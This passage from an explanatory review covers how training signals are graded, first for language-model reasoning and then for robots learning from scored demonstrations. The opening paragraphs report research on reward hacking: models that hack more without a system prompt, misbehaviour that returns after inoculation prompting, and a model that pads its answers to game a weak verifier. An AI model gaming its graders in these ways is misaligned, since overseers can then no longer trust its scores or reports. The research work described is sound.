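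Several readers asked for a version trained on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is to blame, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They did try the same data on other models. It increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. In every case, the models hacked more when the system prompt was removed than when it was kept. There seems to be no independent replication yet, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

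One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with a prompt that asks for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt and shows less of it once the prompt is gone. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the method in training Claude models, but it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The suppressed behaviour can also come back. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained this way on insecure code still showed broader misbehaviour when a prompt told them that they wrote secure code.

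### What better grading costs

The remedy that needs the least labeling is to score a solution by how often solutions like it succeed, instead of by its own final answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a grader on the model's own attempts to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, using no labels beyond the final answers. In the four-option example, a grader that couldn't distinguish the right option from the others would score a guess at about 0.25, and a cutoff of 0.5 would remove it.

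In this table, the model made 96 attempts at each test problem, and a learned grader helped choose among them.

| What the model copied | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions with the highest grades | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own with the highest grades | 12.7% | 3.4% |
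| Human-written solutions, then its own steps with the highest grades from a grader trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The grader in the last row was trained on solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. After the researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps remained. This grader did no better than the one trained only on final answers, which agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues think that recognising a good step was easier for the answer-trained grader than working out the answer, but they warn that this may be peculiar to such problems. If a model has memorised an answer, nonsense followed by that answer succeeds every time, so averaging over attempts at the same problem won't lower its score.

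Harder problems seem to need more specific grading. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a list of criteria for each problem, then trained a small model to score whole solutions against them. They compared graders by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a grader finds the flawed solutions without flagging sound ones. Their grader scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small model given a general description of the flaws and 0.38 for an existing step-by-step grader.

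Training on the new grader's scores raised the share of AIME problems with a soundly reasoned right answer from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Writing the criteria took one call to the large model per problem, whereas scoring every step directly would have taken about 200. But Gemini both wrote the criteria and judged the results. A check against human ratings found no sign that Gemini favoured the new method, though 17.6% of solutions with the top score of 10 were unsound.

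Checking a model's reasoning with a poor rule can give it a new way to cheat. In a small artificial task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to name the features that decided a result. When its explanation was checked exactly, its score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87, averaged over two runs. When only the outcome was rewarded, 137 of 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. When the check tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the result, the model learned to pad its list, in one case naming eight features where three were enough.

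Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer reads the accepted solutions in the four-option example and passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the guesses.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Sound solutions kept | Guesses among the kept solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27% |
| One | 90% | 11% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81% | 4% |
| Three, with independent errors | 73% | 1% |

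If every reviewer mistakenly accepts the same guesses, the share stays at 11% however many reviewers there are. Human reviewers do differ. When Uesato and colleagues had two raters check solutions from the model trained to imitate its own right answers, both raters objected to only a quarter of the solutions that at least one objected to. Copies of one language model are more likely to make the same mistakes.

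A second model can also argue against a solution in front of a judge, but it needs training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) rewarded a critic for convincing a model judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the researchers knew which solutions were right.

Developers can't check any grader by watching the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rewards can rise while the grader accepts a growing share of wrong answers, and that the training record can't identify them. A wrong answer that gets a 1 looks the same in the record as a right one, so someone has to read a sample of the accepted solutions. In the four-option example, a person who reads 100 of them would find about 27 guesses, give or take 4 or 5, which is enough to show that the filter lets many guesses through.

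## What happens when robots learn from scored human demonstrations

Checking only whether a robot succeeded can miss as much as checking only a language model's final answer. Two recordings may both end with a neatly folded shirt even though one operator dropped a sleeve, hesitated and started again. To prefer the better recording, a learner needs a score that reflects the difference. Several groups tested such scores on real robots in 2025 and 2026.

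### A quality label that the policy receives as input

At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then improved the model on each new task with a method they call RECAP:

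1. The robot attempts the task, and in some attempts an operator takes over when something goes wrong. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings so far to predict how much longer the task will take. A failure counts as a very long delay.
3. The value function scores each recorded action, and a cutoff turns the score into a positive or negative label.
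4. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, its input is normally the positive label.

The score compares two forecasts of the remaining work time, made about a second apart. If the value function predicts 60 more seconds before an action and 58 a second later, the action has saved one second. Amin and colleagues usually set the cutoff so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered that share to about 10% because the policy learned from demonstrations was reliable but slow.

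The average-weight identity applies here too. Among actions with a positive label, the share of action a is

π0(a|s) · P(positive | s, a) / P(positive | s),

so a policy that always receives the positive label behaves like one that copied only the positive actions. The two differ in training, because the network also learns from the negative examples what cloth and cardboard do and how the arms move. Engineers can also sharpen the policy at run time by raising the ratio of the two probabilities to a power above 1. Amin and colleagues found that high powers made the movements too aggressive, so they used 1.5 to 2.5 where it helped.

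Learning from its own experience more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The final success rate was at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. For folding T-shirts and shorts, training used only the robot's own attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by about 50%. For box assembly, each round used 600 such attempts and 360 with human corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

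In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say this run used no human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it. They may have collected those episodes without training on them. Until that is clear, the 97% success rate is weak evidence for learning from scored attempts alone.

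The RECAP study also tested advantage-weighted regression, the exponential rule from earlier sections, with the same data and value function. On T-shirts and shorts, it reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than RECAP. The comparison favours using the label as an input over weighting the data, although weighted regression started from a model first trained without the labels. It gives little evidence about the effect of errors in the score, since both methods used the same value function.

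### What the label limits and what it leaves

The design avoids the worst critic errors because its value function learns from recorded returns instead of its own predictions. It also rates situations instead of actions, so it can't pass on an inflated rating for an action nobody tried. An error that is equal in both forecasts cancels out in the subtraction. A large error can still put a bad action above the cutoff, but that action then gets no more weight than any other positive one, as with the sign filters described earlier.

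The value function removes only some of the luck from an action's score. It averages over similar situations, which takes out most of the luck that comes later in the attempt. But the score also uses the one second that followed the action, so a sleeve that falls flat by chance counts in the action's favour. In the first stage of training, the score covers the rest of the episode, including all its luck. Amin and colleagues accept this extra noise because it saves computation, and report that this way of scoring works with large, diverse data.

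A strict cutoff can favour such lucky seconds, just as strict filtering favoured the erratic operators over the steady ones in the earlier example. The laundry policy became faster with the 10% cutoff, so real differences in speed probably outweighed luck in that case.

Human rescues can also make a robot's mistakes look less harmful than they are. Suppose a robot that has crumpled a shirt recovers 20% of the time on its own, and an operator who takes over succeeds 90% of the time. If operators take over half the time, the recorded success rate from a crumpled shirt is 55%. A mistake that crumples the shirt when the chance of success is 80% really lowers that chance by 60 percentage points, but it appears to lower it by 25.

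Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value as Memory*, reduce this error in a similar system. They keep the full recording, add a copy that ends at the takeover and is labeled a failure, and train the value function on a mixture of both. With an equal mix, the estimate for the crumpled shirt would fall from 55% to about 33%.

Their system also uses a binary label with a percentile cutoff, but it gives the policy recent value estimates too, as a record of whether the task is progressing. Adding the estimates raised the success rate by an average of 29.4 points on three real tasks. The version without them used the same kind of label, so the gain doesn't measure label quality. Because the policy receives these estimates, an error in the value function can affect the robot while it works, as well as during training.

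RECAP's most vulnerable assumption is that human corrections always deserve the positive label. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even experts can't intervene with consistent quality. If corrections make up 20% of the recorded actions and 40% of the rest are labelled positive, corrections account for 38% of all positive examples. The policy would learn to copy an operator's clumsy recovery as good behaviour, regardless of the value function's estimate.

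### Bad demonstrations that fail and bad ones that succeed

Tang and colleagues directly tested whether a critic can find the bad actions in a mixed dataset. Their method, AWLS, leaves a trained policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the random noise from which the policy generates each movement. The critic's scores set how much weight each recorded action gets in that training.

The datasets for four simulated hand tasks were half clean demonstrations from a skilled program and half noisy ones, made by adding random noise to the program's movements. On average, a clean action scored higher than a noisy one 88% of the time, and clean actions got 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight of noisy ones. By the identity, a weight ratio of 2.25 raises the clean share of the total weight from 50% to 69%. If only a fifth of the data were clean, the same ratio would raise the clean share to 36%,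 so most of what the learner copied would still be noisy.

Tang and colleagues increased the noise until the skilled program, which normally succeeded almost every time, succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts, so the bad actions were easy to spot. A critic trained on successes can learn a lot from that difference. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people make other kinds of mistakes, such as pausing, taking an indirect path or regripping an object.

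Researchers examined 70 human demonstrations of inserting a tube with a real robot. They marked the problematic steps by hand and checked how many fell in the lower-scoring half of the recording each came from, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Problem | Marked steps | Share in the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 484 | 71% |
| Detour | 978 | 64% |
| Jerky or abrupt movement | 294 | 51% |

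The pattern arises because the critic receives a reward of 1 when the task succeeds, and each step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 1%. The critic can therefore detect pauses and detours, which take extra time, but it gives a jerky movement the same score as a smooth one that takes as long. Even for hesitation, 29% of the marked steps scored in the upper half. These percentages are less certain than the step counts suggest, because neighbouring steps in one recording tend to share the same fault.

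Tang and colleagues then trained on 70 human demonstrations for each of five real tasks. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded on each task. Q-steering refers to two methods, FQL and DSRL, that push the policy towards actions the critic rates highly.

| Method | Drawer and cube | Tube | Screws | Gear | Ball | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 12 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 45 |
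| Q-steering (FQL) | 13 | 14 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 51 |
| Q-steering (DSRL) | 12 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| AWLS | 15 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 65 |

Only the total gain over plain cloning is statistically significant. This comparison did not include the equal-weights control, which removed the benefit in simulation, so some of the 20-point gain could come from the extra training instead of the scores, though the simulated result makes that less likely.

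### Leaving doubtful experience unlabelled

RECAP and the system by Yu and colleagues both label every scored action as either positive or negative. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle category as well. The researchers trained a policy on human demonstrations, then let the robot work without help and kept everything it did, including failures. A critic scored each sequence of eight actions. Sequences above the 60th percentile were labeled good, those below the 40th were labeled bad, and the rest were used for training without a label. All human demonstrations counted as good.

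At run time, the policy receives the good label and proposes 12 action sequences, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest. Simulated tasks used 200 demonstrations and 500 robot attempts, and the real task in the last row used 50 of each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Before the new data | Copy everything | Copy successes only | Labels plus selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
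| Moving a can | 88.0 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| Transporting an object | 84.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 96.0 |
| Fitting a square nut | 78.8 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 93.2 |
| Hanging a tool | 46.4 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Moving a spoon (real robot) | 64.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 |

Each simulated success rate comes from 250 attempts and each real one from 25, so a single attempt with the spoon changes the rate by 4 percentage points. A competing method that picks useful segments out of failed attempts came close on hanging the tool, at 81.2%.

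The unlabelled band probably explains little of this. If the critic's errors are as large as the real differences in quality, and both are normally distributed, a single cutoff at the median mislabels 25% of the sequences. Leaving the middle fifth unlabelled lowers this to 20% of the labelled sequences. The band also excludes sequences based on how close their scores are to the middle, regardless of how unsure the critic is, so a badly overrated sequence that scores far above the 60th percentile still gets a good label. Ren and colleagues did not compare the method with and without the band.

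They did compare ways of assigning the labels on the square-nut task, with only one proposed sequence so that the critic had nothing to choose between:

| A robot attempt counts as good if | Success rate |
|---|---|
| never (only human demonstrations are good) | 85.6% |
| it succeeded | 88.0% |
| the sequence has a high advantage | 88.8% |
| the sequence has a high action value | 91.2% |

The first rule is a crude test of label error because it labels all the robot's attempts at this task bad, although nearly 80% of them succeeded. The identity predicts that a policy given the good label then copies only the people, and the 85.6% result is close to the 84.0% from training longer on the human demonstrations. Wrongly rejecting good behaviour wasted the new data but did no visible harm. None of the rules deliberately made the more dangerous mistake of labelling bad behaviour good.

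The last two rows differ by 2.4 points, which could be chance. In theory the advantage should work better, because action values are high for almost any action when the task is nearly finished. Ren and colleagues defend the simpler score by noting that the critic's action values and state values were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.994 in successful attempts and 0.955 in failed ones. But such a high correlation also means the label mostly separates good situations from bad ones and gives little information about which action to take in a given situation.

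### A critic that chooses among new actions

The clearest evidence of critic error comes from the same study. Ren and colleagues froze the original transport policy, which succeeded 84.0% of the time, and let different critics choose among its proposals.

| Critic | 4 proposals | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates single actions | 79.2% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| Rates sequences of eight actions | 85.2% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
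| Rates single actions and predicts what follows | 85.2% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Rates sequences and predicts what follows | 89.2% | 83.2% | 86.8% | 80.4% |

The robot did worse with the simplest critic than with no critic, and worse still when the critic chose among more proposals, as expected from the winner's curse. Training the critic to predict how the scene would change made the drop in performance smaller, but with 16 proposals the robot was still below 84.0% even with the best critic.

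When Ren and colleagues trained on human demonstrations plus 100 successful attempts, the full method scored 77.6% on the square nut task and 83.2% on the transport task, no better than the original policy. Adding 50 failed attempts raised the scores to 88.0% and 88.8%. They conclude that the critic needs failures to learn what a bad action looks like.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless got a useful score from successful human demonstrations alone. One likely reason is that their critic only weighted recorded actions, while this one also chose among new actions. The tasks and critics differ too much to be sure, but this explanation fits the rest of the evidence that critic errors do less harm when the critic can't choose new actions.

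### Scoring a demonstration by its effect on the robot

A demonstration that looks good can also teach the robot badly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes CUPID, a method that traces a trained policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Engineers can use the results to decide which demonstrations to keep. Agia applied CUPID to demonstrations of mixed quality, to data with misleading correlations, and to the search for strategies that stay reliable at test time.

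The average-weight identity shows what such a score measures in the simplest case, where all n demonstrations start from the same state. If one demonstration of action a gets a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1, the policy's success rate J changes by about

ε · (Q(a) − J) / n,

where Q(a) is the chance that the action succeeds when the robot does it on the job. The influence is therefore an advantage divided by the number of demonstrations, and it is measured under the conditions in which the robot works.

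A change in conditions between recording and use can reverse the ranking of demonstrations. Suppose half of 100 demonstrations lift a mug by the handle and half by the rim. In the recording studio, the handle grip is quicker and succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the rim grip, so any score based on the studio recordings ranks the handle grip higher. In the kitchen, where mugs stand at odd angles, the handle grip succeeds 50% of the time and the rim grip 80%. The policy that copies both succeeds 65% of the time in the kitchen. Each handle demonstration lowers that rate by about 0.15 percentage points, and each rim demonstration raises it by about the same amount.

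The method introduces a new source of luck, because the score depends on how the robot's own attempts turned out. With 20 attempts in the kitchen, ten per grip, the measured gap between the grips would typically be off by about 20 points, compared with a true gap of 30. With 100 attempts, it would be off by about 9. The method needs no critic, but it still has modelling error because influence functions are approximations.

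### Luck on real robots

None of these five studies isolated the effect of luck. RECAP came closest because its value function averages over luck, but Amin and colleagues didn't compare that score with the raw return on a task where chance was known to matter. The most direct evidence is for critic error, and it comes from the test that increased the number of proposals and from the shuffled weights in AWLS. The only evidence for label error is the rule that rejected every robot attempt.

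Measuring how much luck affects an action's result requires repeating the action many times from the same starting position. Reliably telling an action that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 200 attempts of each, and someone has to crumple the shirt the same way before each attempt. This is easy in a simulator, but the simulator has to include the chance events that affect real robots, such as cardboard sheets sticking together.
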